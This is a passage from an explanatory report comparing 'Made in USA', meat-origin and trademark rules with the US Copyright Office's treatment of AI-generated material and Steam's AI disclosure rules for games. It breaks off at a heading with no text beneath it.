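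The FTC doesn't approve claims in advance. Sellers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and must have "competent and reliable evidence" before they make the claim. McGuireWoods' *As FTC Increases Enforcement of Made in USA Claims, Companies Should Prepare* reports that the president ordered the FTC in March 2026 to consider requiring online marketers to verify origin claims.

### California's fixed percentages

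Until 2015, a single foreign part could disqualify a product from being labelled "Made in USA" in California. Crowell & Moring's *California Changes Its 'Made in the USA' Labeling Standard* explains that a product with tiny foreign screws would probably have met the FTC's standard but failed California's. Manufacturers faced class actions and came to see the label as virtually impossible to use. Faegre Drinker's *California Steps Back from Strict Made in USA Label Requirements* calls keeping separate stock for California "economically prohibitive".

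The California Legislature (2015) then allowed foreign parts to make up as much as 5% of a product's final wholesale value, or 10% if the manufacturer can't get those parts in the United States. A manufacturer can't use the higher limit merely because the American part costs more (FindLaw, *California Code, Business and Professions Code*). Under a similar rule for AI, the expense of a human illustrator would not be a valid excuse.

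A percentage is easier to apply than "negligible". But if wholesale value means the wholesale price, this percentage has the same problem as the value share of Energizer's flashlight, which rose with the selling price. An AI draft that costs five cents to generate is within the 5% limit for any article that sells for a dollar or more.

California also leaves less room for a qualified claim. Sierra IP Law's *Made in the USA* reads the state's statute as not distinguishing between qualified and unqualified claims. On that reading, a seller at 6% might be unable to make even a qualified claim.

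Another California law concerns who made a product instead of where. Under the section reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a company can sell goods as made by blind workers only if blind people did at least 75% of the hours of direct labour. This seems a natural model for "human-made", since both labels are about the worker, but counting hours makes sense only when everyone works at roughly human speed. If a chatbot takes 20 seconds to write an article, a person who then edits it for one minute has done 75% of the work by time.

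### "Product of USA" on meat

Meat had a much looser rule. The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) let companies label meat "Product of USA" even if it was only minimally processed in the United States. A company could import pork from a pig that had spent its whole life abroad, slice and package it in Oklahoma, and sell it as American.

Ranching and farming groups petitioned FSIS to change this, and FSIS commissioned a survey. FSIS's *Analyzing Consumers’ Value of “Product of USA” Labeling Claims* (2022) describes a plan to question adults who did most of their household's grocery shopping and had bought beef or pork in the previous six months. Respondents were asked what they would pay for meat that met each of several possible meanings of the label, which used different combinations of "born", "raised", "slaughtered" and "processed".

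In its final rule, FSIS (2024) states that "most consumers" thought the label meant that all four steps happened in the United States, but the National Agricultural Law Center's *USDA Finalizes Voluntary Product of USA Rule* gives the figure as 47%, which is less than half. FSIS refers to combined results, so it may have had more than this one answer in mind. I doubt the discrepancy matters much to the case for changing the rule, because a label that misleads nearly half of shoppers is bad enough.

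FSIS also received 3,364 comments, including more than 3,000 from consumers who supported the change, but people who write to a regulator about meat labels are not typical shoppers.

Since 1 January 2026, "Product of USA" and "Made in the USA" have required that the animal be born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. For a product with several ingredients, all the meat must meet that test, and all other ingredients except spices and flavourings must be domestic. Companies must keep records that support the claim. They can still advertise a late step done in the United States if they name it, so the imported pork can carry "Sliced and Packaged in Oklahoma". FSIS guidance prefers this kind of wording to "Processed in the United States", which could refer to many different steps.

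Trade associations asked for less strict tests. Some wanted a substantial transformation test, which they said would make the country of slaughter the country of origin. Another proposed allowing the label for animals that had spent more than 95% of their lives in the United States. FSIS refused both proposals because they didn't match what consumers thought the label meant. It also refused an exception for chicks and turkey poults that arrive within 48 hours of hatching, although the survey had asked only about beef and pork.

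FSIS requires every step, so a lot of work at one step can't make up for a missing one. If "human-made" required a person to plan, draft and revise a text, a chatbot's draft would not qualify even after an editor spent a month rewriting it. Token edits would be very unlikely to get around the rule, but it would also exclude a novel that someone spent four years writing from a chatbot's one-paragraph outline, much as the FSIS rule excludes chickens imported as day-old chicks.

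FSIS started from what buyers believed and fitted its definition to that, a method that may be more useful than the rule itself. A survey could at least show whether readers expect "human-made" to allow an AI spelling check, a question that can't be settled by reasoning about the nature of origin.

### *Dastar* and the origin of an edited work

American trademark law also prohibits false claims about origin, and in 2003 the Supreme Court had to apply that prohibition to an edited work.

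Twentieth Century Fox's television series *Crusade in Europe*, based on General Eisenhower's war memoir, first aired in 1949. Fox didn't renew the copyright, so from 1977 anyone could copy the series. In 1995 the company Dastar bought tapes of it and cut the 26 episodes to slightly more than half their original length. It added a new opening, new credits, chapter titles and narrated introductions, and removed references to the book. Dastar sold the result as *World War II Campaigns in Europe*, named its own employees as the producers and didn't mention the original series.

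Fox and two video companies sued Dastar under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids a "false designation of origin" for goods. They accused Dastar of reverse passing off, or selling someone else's product as one's own. The lower courts agreed and awarded them twice Dastar's profits.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003). Justice Scalia held that the "origin" of goods is the producer of the physical product, in this case the videotapes. Dastar had made the tapes, so it was their origin. Dastar would have lost if it had bought the other side's tapes and put them in new boxes.

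Scalia didn't deny the objection that someone who buys a novel cares more about who wrote it than about who printed it. His main answer was that copyright law already governs the copying of creative works, and that once a copyright expires, the public may copy the work without giving credit. If trademark law then required credit, it would restore part of the protection that had expired.

Scalia also thought the search for an origin might never end, and he refused to require a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries." A film of *Carmen Jones* might have to credit MGM, Oscar Hammerstein for the musical, Bizet for the opera, and Mérimée for the story. The footage in *Crusade* came from military and newsreel camera crews, who arguably had a better claim than Fox to be its origin.

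A chatbot's draft has even more sources, if one counts every text in its training data. Labelling rules for goods deal with this problem by limiting how far back inputs are traced. FTC staff ignore the petroleum in the clock radio, and FSIS ignores where an animal's parents were born. A "human-made" rule could likewise count what a chatbot contributed to a particular book and ignore what the author had learned from one before.

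Under *Dastar*, a publisher that prints a chatbot's novel under a person's name has probably not given a false origin for the goods, because the publisher did produce the physical books. But a separate part of the Lanham Act covers advertising that misrepresents the "nature, characteristics [or] qualities" of goods. Scalia wrote that if Dastar's advertising had given buyers the impression that its video was quite different from the original series, the other side might have had a claim under that part. A competitor might have a similar claim against a publisher that advertised a chatbot's novel as "written without AI." Such a claim would be much harder to make if the publisher advertised nothing about how the book was written.

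### Whether anything would count as human-made

A "human-made" claim on the FTC's model would require a person to have done all the significant writing and editing, with at most negligible AI content. Neither flood article would meet that standard, because the chatbot supplied the substance of one and reworded every sentence of the other. Such rewording is significant processing, even though the reporter did the harder work on that article. Both articles could carry a qualified claim, but that wouldn't settle whether either also needed an AI label.

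One objection to a strict "human-made" standard is that hardly any modern work would meet it. Writers use software to correct their grammar, transcribe their interviews and summarise their search results, and much of that software now contains AI. Under California's old rule, a single foreign screw could bar a manufacturer from using the "Made in USA" label. If one machine-corrected comma disqualified a book in the same way, the "human-made" label would be useless to most writers.

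But the FTC's standard already makes that allowance. A corrected comma is negligible, and so is a search summary that leaves no trace in the text. Transcription is harder to classify because an article's quotations come straight from the transcript, but a reporter who checks them against the recording has a good case for calling it negligible. Judging a contribution by its function also seems safer than allowing a fixed share, such as 5% of the words, because the solution to a murder mystery can take up less than that.

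It also isn't a problem in itself if few works qualify. Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* compares voluntary "human-made" labels to the controlled designations of origin on French wine, which are valuable partly because most wine can't use them. Some organisations already certify books as human-written (see "Book rules under which later editing does not remove the label"). A writer who doesn't qualify can say what the AI did, or say nothing. The objection would be much stronger if every work that failed the test had to carry an AI label.

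Proof is a bigger problem. A harness manufacturer has invoices for its buckles and can ask its suppliers to certify where the parts came from. The FTC lets manufacturers rely on such certificates in good faith. An author could ask an editor or translator for a similar certificate, which might have helped Mia Ballard, who says that an editor made the AI-assisted changes to *Shy Girl*. But if a certificate is false, an investigator can still trace a buckle to its factory, whereas there is usually no way to trace a sentence to its source.

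The Leiden article considers whether creators should document their creative process, or perhaps leave in imperfections as a sign of authenticity. Relying on imperfections would reward token edits, since a machine's text can have typos too. Documentation is better, but it favours people who keep their drafts. A novelist who wrote every word but threw the notebooks away would have no way to support an honest claim.

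## The US Copyright Office's test of what a person authored

The US Copyright Office considers the human-made and AI-generated parts of a work separately. It registers what a person created and excludes what the AI generated, so it never has to decide whether the whole work is AI-made. A "Made in USA" claim, by contrast, describes a whole product, even when the seller qualifies it.

Copyright worked this way long before generative AI. If a publisher adds an introduction and drawings to a novel whose copyright has expired, the publisher's copyright covers only the additions, and anyone may still copy the novel. The Office treats AI-generated material much like the novel in this example.

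Authors don't have to register, because copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work. But courts presume that a registered copyright is valid, and registration lets the owner sue for infringement in federal court. The Office receives about half a million applications a year.

### Human authorship

The Office requires human authorship. It registers material only if a person, not a machine, determined the expression that the applicant claims. Expression is the particular wording, picture or sound, and doesn't include facts or ideas, because nobody can own them.

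The leading case is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which a company accused of copying a photograph argued that the picture had no author because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". In *Dastar*, a trademark case, the origin of a videotape was the company that produced the tape, but authorship in copyright does not depend on who printed the book.

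The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites two later cases about non-human authors. In one, a court held that a monkey can't register the photographs it takes. The other concerned a book of messages supposedly from spiritual beings. Its publisher could own the copyright in the selection and arrangement of the messages, but not in the messages themselves. The second case is a close precedent for AI because the court separated what people had arranged from words that no person claimed to have written.

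Effort doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a dispute about a telephone directory, that labour alone doesn't earn a copyright. A copyright examiner would therefore ignore the hours of labour that Judge Maletz compared in the Stride-Rite case.

### Filling in the application

To register the chatbot's article on flood defences, the editor who rewrote half of it must use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no space for excluding AI material. In the "Author Created" field, the editor claims the human part, for example as "text" and "revisions and modifications to AI generated text". The editor doesn't list the chatbot or its maker as an author. Under "Material Excluded", the editor enters something like "some text generated by AI", and under "New Material Included" claims the human part again. The editor submits the complete article, including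 the sentences that the registration won't cover.

These phrases come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the transcript of a webinar for applicants. In one hypothetical example, an applicant has written a novel that includes chatbot passages, some of which he revised. His registration would cover his own text and his revisions, but not the chatbot passages he left unchanged. He doesn't have to identify those passages, and the Office promises never to ask for a spreadsheet of every AI use.

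AI material is de minimis, or too small to count, if it would not be creative enough for copyright on its own even if a person had made it. Applicants can ignore such material, but they must disclose any other AI material and exclude it from their claim. The webinar applied this test to a series of hypothetical works.

| Work | What the AI did | Must the applicant disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Checked spelling and grammar, inserted page numbers, generated the table of contents | No |
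| Reality TV episode | Blurred faces and number plates | No |
| Period film | Removed mud from a costume, after an editor had done one frame | No |
| Old Elvis Presley recording | Isolated the voice, removed noise, converted mono to stereo | No |
| Picture of a car and a deer | Sharpened it, or turned the background from green to blue | No |
| The same picture | Created the forest behind the car and the deer | Yes |
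| Children's book in verse | Supplied two rhyming lines, six or seven times | Yes |
| Film remake | Recreated the New York skyline and produced some special effects | Yes |

An audience member asked how much AI material is too much. Robert Kasunic, who runs the Office's registration policy, replied that there is no rule about the number of words, pixels or notes. The answer depends partly on quality, so a short AI poem would need disclosure while a long AI-generated index might not.

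Because the test measures creativity, it can miss changes that matter greatly to readers. If a chatbot corrects a reporter's grammar and also changes the height of the embankment from three metres to four, the new figure is de minimis because nobody can copyright a number. A rule against deception would have to treat the changed height as more serious than a page of restyled sentences (see "The EU AI Act's tests of changed meaning and editorial responsibility").

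Ideas also don't count under the test. Another imaginary applicant with writer's block asked a chatbot for character names, major plot points, chapter titles and dialogue. She used the answers to brainstorm but wrote the whole book herself, so she has nothing to disclose. Kasunic added that a high-level storyline from an AI would generally be an idea too. A crime writer could therefore take the solution to a murder from a chatbot without disclosing it, while the children's author must disclose a few rhymes. The FTC's reasoning about the Swiss watch movement would suggest the opposite result, because the mystery depends on its solution and the children's book could do without the rhymes.

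The reporter whose article a chatbot restyled could more easily register the version written before the restyling. That application would contain no AI material, so the reporter would have nothing to disclose. The webinar describes a similar case, in which a woman writes her memoir in Japanese and has an AI translate it into English. The Office would probably refuse to register the translation, but she can register the Japanese original, and anyone who copies the English version will have infringed her copyright in the original.

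This is sensible for copyright, and the U.S. Copyright Office recommends it as giving the "cleanest claim". But it would be a strange way to decide on a label, because the public would be reading a different version from the one the Office examined.

### Decisions on a comic and four pictures

Kristina Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without mentioning that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. The Office didn't question the application until Kashtanova announced on social media that the Office had registered AI artwork. In February 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one covering the text, which Kashtanova wrote, and the selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. The new registration excludes the individual pictures, although Kashtanova had used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts to get them. The Office accepted that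 Kashtanova's own edits to a picture could count as human authorship.

Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art contest at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the government's side of a lawsuit Allen later brought, describes how he made it. He entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times and got four pictures each time. He chose one, had Midjourney produce variations on it, and chose again. Then he fixed flaws in Photoshop and used software to increase the resolution.

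An examiner found "new creative authorship" in the finished picture and offered to register Allen's contribution if he excluded the Midjourney image. Allen declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office made its refusal final on 5 September 2023, according to *Algorithmic Artistry*. Allen could probably have had a copyright for his Photoshop work, though he is often presented as someone who did too little to get one.

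Ankit Sahni fed his own photograph into an AI painting app called RAGHAV and chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style, and the result was *SURYAST*. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), a review board affirmed the refusal to register it. Ladhani (2026) explains in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* that the board thought RAGHAV had controlled where many of the expressive elements went. The board also couldn't separate Sahni's contribution from the app's.

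Kashtanova did better with *Rose Enigma*, which began as a hand drawing. Kashtanova put the drawing into the image generator Stable Diffusion with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The drawing was still clearly visible in the output. Kashtanova excluded everything else from the copyright claim, and the Office registered the unaltered human part. Ladhani argues that the drawing's visibility is one of the main differences between *Rose Enigma* and *SURYAST*.

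These two pictures are the Office's closest cases to the restyled flood article, because in both a machine reworked something a person had made. If the reporter's quotations, examples and turns of phrase are still recognisable, the article is like *Rose Enigma*. If the chatbot has replaced all the expression and kept only the facts, the reporter has a weaker claim than the one made for *SURYAST*, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

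Every piece of the picture *A Single Piece of American Cheese* came from AI. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, generated a picture and then improved it by inpainting, which means selecting an area and having the AI fill it in again. He picked his favourite from several results each time. He made roughly 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025).

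The Office refused the picture in August 2024 but registered it on 30 January 2025 for the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. Invoke (2025) had not claimed the individual pieces. In *Cheese and AI*, the copyright scholar Patry (2025) points out that the edited picture doesn't look very different from the first, and that the changes took only ten minutes.

Keirsey got a registration after ten minutes of editing, but Allen's 624 prompts gave him no rights in the Midjourney image. The outcomes differ because the two men asked for different things. Keirsey claimed only an arrangement of AI-generated pieces, so someone else could probably reuse one of those pieces in a different picture without infringing his copyright. The Office also doesn't reward effort, so the number of hours or prompts couldn't have decided either case.

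The cheese picture shows that copyright registration is no substitute for an AI label. A person owns a copyright in the picture, but a shopper who asked whether AI had made it would still expect the answer to be "yes".

### The January 2025 report

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), published the day before the Office registered Keirsey's picture, concludes that existing law is adequate and that examiners must still decide case by case. It distinguishes using AI to assist a person's creativity, which doesn't affect copyright, from using it to "stand in for" that creativity, which does.

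The report concludes that prompts don't give the user enough control to be the author of the output, at least with "current generally available technology". To illustrate this, the Office's staff asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. Gemini produced the cat, but according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), it left out the highly detailed wood setting that the prompt also asked for. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the AI had to make up, including the cat's breed, pose, expression and the clothes under its robe. The AI also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

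A person can still have rights in an AI output if something they made earlier is perceptible in it, as in *Rose Enigma*. They can also have rights if they creatively select and arrange AI material, as Keirsey did, or creatively modify the output. The editor who rewrote half of the flood article would rely on modification.

The perceptibility principle is hard to reconcile with what the Office said about translation in 2023. The scenes in the Japanese memoir, and the order in which its author tells them, should be easy to recognise in an AI's English translation. She might have a claim to those parts of the translation under the 2025 reasoning, even if nobody holds copyright in the English sentences.

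### Whether detailed prompting is authorship

Allen argues that his prompts expressed his own artistic conception. He specified the subject, tone, colours, composition and style, and refined them more than 600 times. Photographers are authors even though the camera does most of the physical work, and even when a picture turns out well by luck. Allen also relies on a 1951 case about engravings, in which the court remarked that an artist startled by "a clap of thunder" could adopt the accidental result as their own.

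The Office compares a prompter to an art collector who commissions a painting. The collector can describe what they want and reject several attempts, but the painter is still the author. Repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't change this, because it is merely "re-rolling" the dice, according to the report as quoted by the National Law Review. The Office responds to the thunderclap example by saying that the engraver would be adopting a slip of their own hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt a picture that Midjourney made. Allen concedes that picking a shell from a beach may not make it yours.

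The Office's brief supports this with examples of how loosely Midjourney followed prompts. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with an ear missing, and at least one that looked unhappy.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a three-word prompt leaves almost everything open but a three-page prompt might not. The Office couldn't test Allen's own prompts because he refused to disclose them, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. His refusal hurts his case, but it also means that nobody has compared what he asked for with what he got.

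The Office's best point is that it found no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. He could accept or reject a whole picture, but he couldn't keep the sky and change the dress. The variations feature did let him carry a picture's general style and composition forward, so the point is slightly overstated. But he had nothing like the control of a photographer, who knows what moving a lamp will do to the shadows.

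Newer tools weaken this argument. The brief concedes in a footnote that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which can edit a picture step by step from plain-English instructions. Someone who tells such a model to move the lamp, lengthen the dress and darken the curtain, and gets exactly those changes, is doing something close to what the photographer in *Burrow-Giles* did. The report explicitly limits its conclusion about prompts to current technology, so the Office could change its position without a change in the law. A labelling rule based on the same reasoning would need regular revision, and a picture made from the same prompt might count as AI-made with one tool and human-made with another.

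Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance* also questions the Office's logic. It notes that someone who directs a human artist can sometimes be a joint author, and criticizes the Office for not clearly explaining why a person with enough influence over an AI's output can't be seen as directing the AI.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination and arrangement* (2025) objects that inpainting is also a way of prompting, so the Office shouldn't favour it over other prompts. In its view, the only test should be whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. This seems right as far as it goes. If drawing a box to place a tree counts, typing "on the left" should count too, provided the tree ends up there.

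### Thaler and Allen in court

Courts have settled how to treat applications that claim no human authorship. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* reports that he described the picture in his application as autonomously created by a machine and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Office refused, and Thaler sued.

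A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that the Copyright Act requires a human being to have authored the work "in the first instance". Among its reasons, the court noted that the Act makes most copyrights last for the author's life plus 70 years and lets a widow or widower inherit certain rights, which would make no sense if the author were a machine. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

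That ended the case but settled very little about works made partly by a person and partly by AI. Thaler had insisted that the machine did everything, so the judges didn't have to say how much a person must contribute for a work to be copyrightable.

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal court in Colorado, is a better test. Allen asked for judgment in August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office responded in January 2026 and asked for judgment in its favour. Law360's tracking page for the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, lists no later development, and the court does not appear to have ruled.

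The ruling may be narrower than either side's supporters hope. It will concern a tool from 2022 and prompts that the judge can't read. The Office also argues that even if Allen wins, the court can't order the Office to register the picture and can only send the application back to be reconsidered.

### Overstated claims and the penalty for them

An applicant gains by claiming too much, because a registration that covers a whole novel is worth more than one that excludes half of it. The Office has no routine way of checking who wrote which half, so a novelist who didn't disclose using a chatbot would probably get the registration. Ladhani warns that uncertainty about the standard may lead some creators to hide their use of AI. The two best-known corrections happened because the applicants attracted attention. Kashtanova posted about the comic, and Allen's prize made national news.

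The Office can cancel a registration if it learns that the applicant left out essential information. Separately, a court hearing an infringement suit can disregard the registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act if the applicant knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth.

In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court made it harder to prove that an applicant knew of an inaccuracy. The applicant must have been aware of it or wilfully blind to it, and an honest mistake about the law excuses them just as one about the facts does. Someone who sincerely believed that 600 prompts made them an author might therefore keep their registration. That excuse has become less convincing since the Office published its guidance in March 2023, but not all applicants read it.

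The condition about refusal may also be hard to meet. In a 2023 webinar, the U.S. Copyright Office said that disclosing AI material only occasionally leads to a refusal, and that most mixed works need only a limit on the claim. An applicant who hid a chatbot's contribution could therefore argue that an honest application would have succeeded. The Office would presumably reply that it refuses anyone who claims AI material and won't exclude it, as it refused Allen. It could also cite *Oliver v. Meow Wolf*, a 2023 case in which a court invalidated a registration because the owner had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work.

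A registration doesn't give anyone rights over the AI material, even if it remains valid. If a rival copies only the paragraphs the chatbot wrote, the novelist should lose an infringement suit, even if the certificate covers those paragraphs. Lying therefore gains the applicant less than it seems to, provided someone discovers the lie.

A company sued for copying a novel can save a lot of money by showing that a chatbot wrote the passages in question. It can demand drafts and question the author under oath, which no bookshop or reader can do. Honest authors therefore have a reason to keep records of their prompts and edits, and Invoke launched a tool for this along with its registration (see "C2PA, which records edits instead of setting a threshold"). But very few works ever reach court, and an author who doesn't expect to sue anyone has little to fear from such scrutiny.

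### Using the test to decide on labels

Readers get none of this information in a useful form. The exclusion appears in a public registration record, but the entry may be only "some text generated by AI", which could describe a few rhymes or nine chapters. The book itself carries no notice, and an author who doesn't register it doesn't have to disclose anything to the Office.

A publisher could truthfully advertise *A Single Piece of American Cheese* as "Registered with the US Copyright Office", and many people would take that to mean that a human had made the picture. FTC staff would recognise the technique from the camera company that praised its American lenses.

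One strength of the stand-alone question as a threshold test is that token edits don't change the answer. The question applies only to the AI material, so adding human material makes no difference. An editor who corrects some commas in a chatbot's article gains no copyright and still has to exclude the article from the copyright claim. An editor who adds a thousand original words gains a copyright in those words, but the chatbot's paragraphs stay excluded until someone rewrites them. Under the value-share formula, the same editor could have made the whole article count as human-made in a few seconds.

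But a rule that required a label whenever the AI material passed this test would cover a lot of mostly human work. The bar for copyright is low, so the children's book would need a label for its handful of rhymes, and nearly any article with a few AI-written sentences might need one too. The test would be more useful for deciding which work doesn't need a label. Blurring number plates, correcting spelling and cleaning up a recording are sensible exemptions, as long as a separate rule covers small edits that change what people understand from the work.

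It would also treat the two flood articles oddly. The restyled article contains more AI expression, so its publisher would have more to disclose, even though a reporter did all the research. The editor of the other article could avoid the label by rewriting the remaining half, without anyone having visited the embankment.

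## Steam's rule on AI content that reaches the player

Buyers of computer games get more information about AI use than book buyers, who can rarely learn from the Copyright Office's records how much a chatbot wrote. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, shows a statement about AI on a game's store page. Valve, which runs Steam, has required developers to write this statement since January 2024.

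Valve's current test depends mainly on where AI material ends up. Developers have to disclose a generated picture if it appears in the game or its advertising, but not if it never leaves the studio.

### How the rule changed

Valve's concern was at first legal. In 2023 a developer complained that Steam wouldn't accept any game that used AI. Valve replied that its reviews reflected copyright law and were "not an added layer of our opinion", according to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*. In January 2024 Valve decided to admit most such games if developers described their use of AI in the questionnaire they already filled in before release.

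That questionnaire, Valve's *Content Survey*, split AI content in two. Pre-generated content was anything "created with the help of AI tools during development", and the examples were art, code and sound. Live-generated content is whatever AI tools create while someone is playing, such as a character's improvised replies. Developers who use live generation must also explain how they stop it from producing illegal material. Players can report illegal live content from inside the game, as GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) explains. (The EU has an exemption for live game content, covered in "The EU AI Act's tests of changed meaning and editorial responsibility".)

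The phrase "with the help of" was so broad that a programmer who asked a chatbot to find a bug would arguably have had something to declare. In January 2026 Valve rewrote the form to say that "efficiency gains" from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus". According to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*, the form now covers AI used to create content that ships with the game and "is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and translations. It also covers the store page, marketing materials and items for Steam's community pages. There is still a separate question about content generated live, with a warning that Valve will remove a game if its developer doesn't install adequate safeguards.

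Valve doesn't seem to have moved the threshold since then, but it has said more about enforcement. In a notice of 3 November, *Updates to the Pre-Release Review Process* (2026), the company said that its reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

### One picture on its way into a game

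Suppose an artist working on an adventure game asks an image generator for a ruined lighthouse to get ideas, then paints a lighthouse based on that picture. The studio uses the painting as a texture, the image that covers the surface of a 3D model. It may have to disclose the use of AI, depending on which version of Steam's form it filled in and how the artist worked.

| What the studio does | 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
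|---|---|---|
| Keeps the AI picture as internal concept art | Disclose | No need |
| Puts the AI picture in a trailer or on the store page | Disclose | Disclose |
| Ships a texture painted from scratch, with the AI picture as a reference | Arguably disclose | Probably no need |
| Ships a texture painted on top of the AI picture | Disclose | Disclose, though heavy repainting leaves some doubt |
| Ships the AI picture itself as the texture | Disclose | Disclose |

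The third row is doubtful because the new form still refers to "the use of AI in creating content that ships". That wording, read literally, could include a painting whose composition came from an image generator. 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI* takes the more natural view that a studio can use an image generator to think up concept art without disclosing it, as long as players never see the result.

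On that view, the need to disclose depends largely on whether the artist started with a blank canvas. One artist might paint over 95% of an AI picture and leave a patch of generated sky, while another might copy the whole composition by eye. Only the first texture contains AI material, although the two could look nearly identical and the second might take more from the AI picture. Valve gives no minimum amount and no exception for heavy editing, so the first artist's studio should disclose the patch of sky. The Copyright Office would probably call the same patch de minimis.

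The second row creates an odd incentive for studios to keep their concept art private. Studios often publish concept art to show fans how they made a game. If the lighthouse picture appears in that promotional material, the studio has to disclose it, but a studio that used the picture in the same way and never published it does not.

Code is harder to classify. The 2024 wording named it, but the 2026 examples leave it out. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* infers that coding assistants are now exempt, which is probably what Valve intended. But code ships with a game and determines how enemies move and whether a jump feels right. If players "consume" a game's music, it is hard to say why they don't also consume its rules. The form also has a separate question about code that AI generates during play, so code can count if AI writes it live, even though the same code would probably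 not count if AI had written it before release.

A game with hand-drawn art and entirely machine-written code may therefore need no disclosure, while a hand-coded game with one generated poster on a wall must disclose it. FTC staff, who judged the watch's cheap Swiss movement by its function, would probably find this strange. The rule makes more sense if the label exists to protect illustrators, actors and translators, or if players care more about art than code.

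Under a similar rule for magazines, both flood articles would need a disclosure, since readers would see a chatbot's sentences in each. The yes-or-no answer wouldn't distinguish them, but Valve also asks developers to describe what the AI did. Descriptions such as "a chatbot restyled our reporter's article" and "an editor rewrote a chatbot's draft" would give readers almost all the information missing from the yes-or-no answer. The system works well only if developers write descriptions like these.

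### Disputes over three games

A remake of the first *Tomb Raider* shows how a description can confuse people. According to its Steam page, AI tools had supported "early exploration and temporary development content", and people had "either replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets. Many players vowed never to play the game. The studio, Crystal Dynamics, then told the games site Eurogamer that all finished content was "human-crafted".

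Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) points out that, if this was true, the studio had no need to disclose anything. Whether that's right depends on the word "refined". Steam's rule doesn't cover an AI asset that a person replaced, because it's no longer in the game, but it does cover one that a person refined, because it's still partly AI-made. Crystal Dynamics could honestly have made both statements if it considers a refined AI image to be human-crafted, but many players wouldn't agree. It may also have had nothing to declare and disclosed out of caution, in which case it was criticised for disclosing more than Valve required.

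The second dispute was over *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, which the French studio Sandfall Interactive released in April 2025 with a few AI-generated textures. Sandfall said the textures were placeholders it had missed before release, and that it replaced them within days. In December the Indie Game Awards named it Game of the Year, then withdrew the award after Sandfall confirmed it had used some generative AI, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned USD660 million this year*. The organisers said the studio had told them it had used no generative AI.

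Valve's rule and the award's rule lead to different results for the same textures. Under Valve's, the placeholders required disclosure only until a patch removed them. The award's organisers asked whether the studio had used generative AI at all during development, so removing the textures made no difference. Their rule is closer to "Any AI?", the strictest question in *D2C-Routing*. It is easy to state, but under it, a few forgotten textures in a large game were as serious as a game made entirely of them. The organisers' better argument was that they had asked a direct question and got a wrong answer.

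*The Alters*, a science-fiction game by the Polish company 11 bit studios, shipped with AI-generated text and no AI disclosure on its Steam page. In June 2025 players noticed that the text on a background screen began with a chatbot's offer of a revised version. Some Portuguese subtitles began with a chatbot's introduction to its translation. 11 bit studios said that the screen text was a placeholder it had forgotten to replace, and that it had used AI to translate some videos added shortly before release. It said the machine-translated text made up about 0.3% of the words in the game and admitted that it should have told players.

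That 0.3% would be negligible under most of the value and percentage rules for goods, but Valve's rule makes no exception for small amounts. More worryingly, players caught the text because nobody had deleted the chatbot's opening remarks. If an employee had taken a minute to delete them, the game would have contained just as much AI translation, but probably nobody would have noticed. Players are good at finding careless uses of AI, which aren't necessarily the largest.

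### How many games disclose

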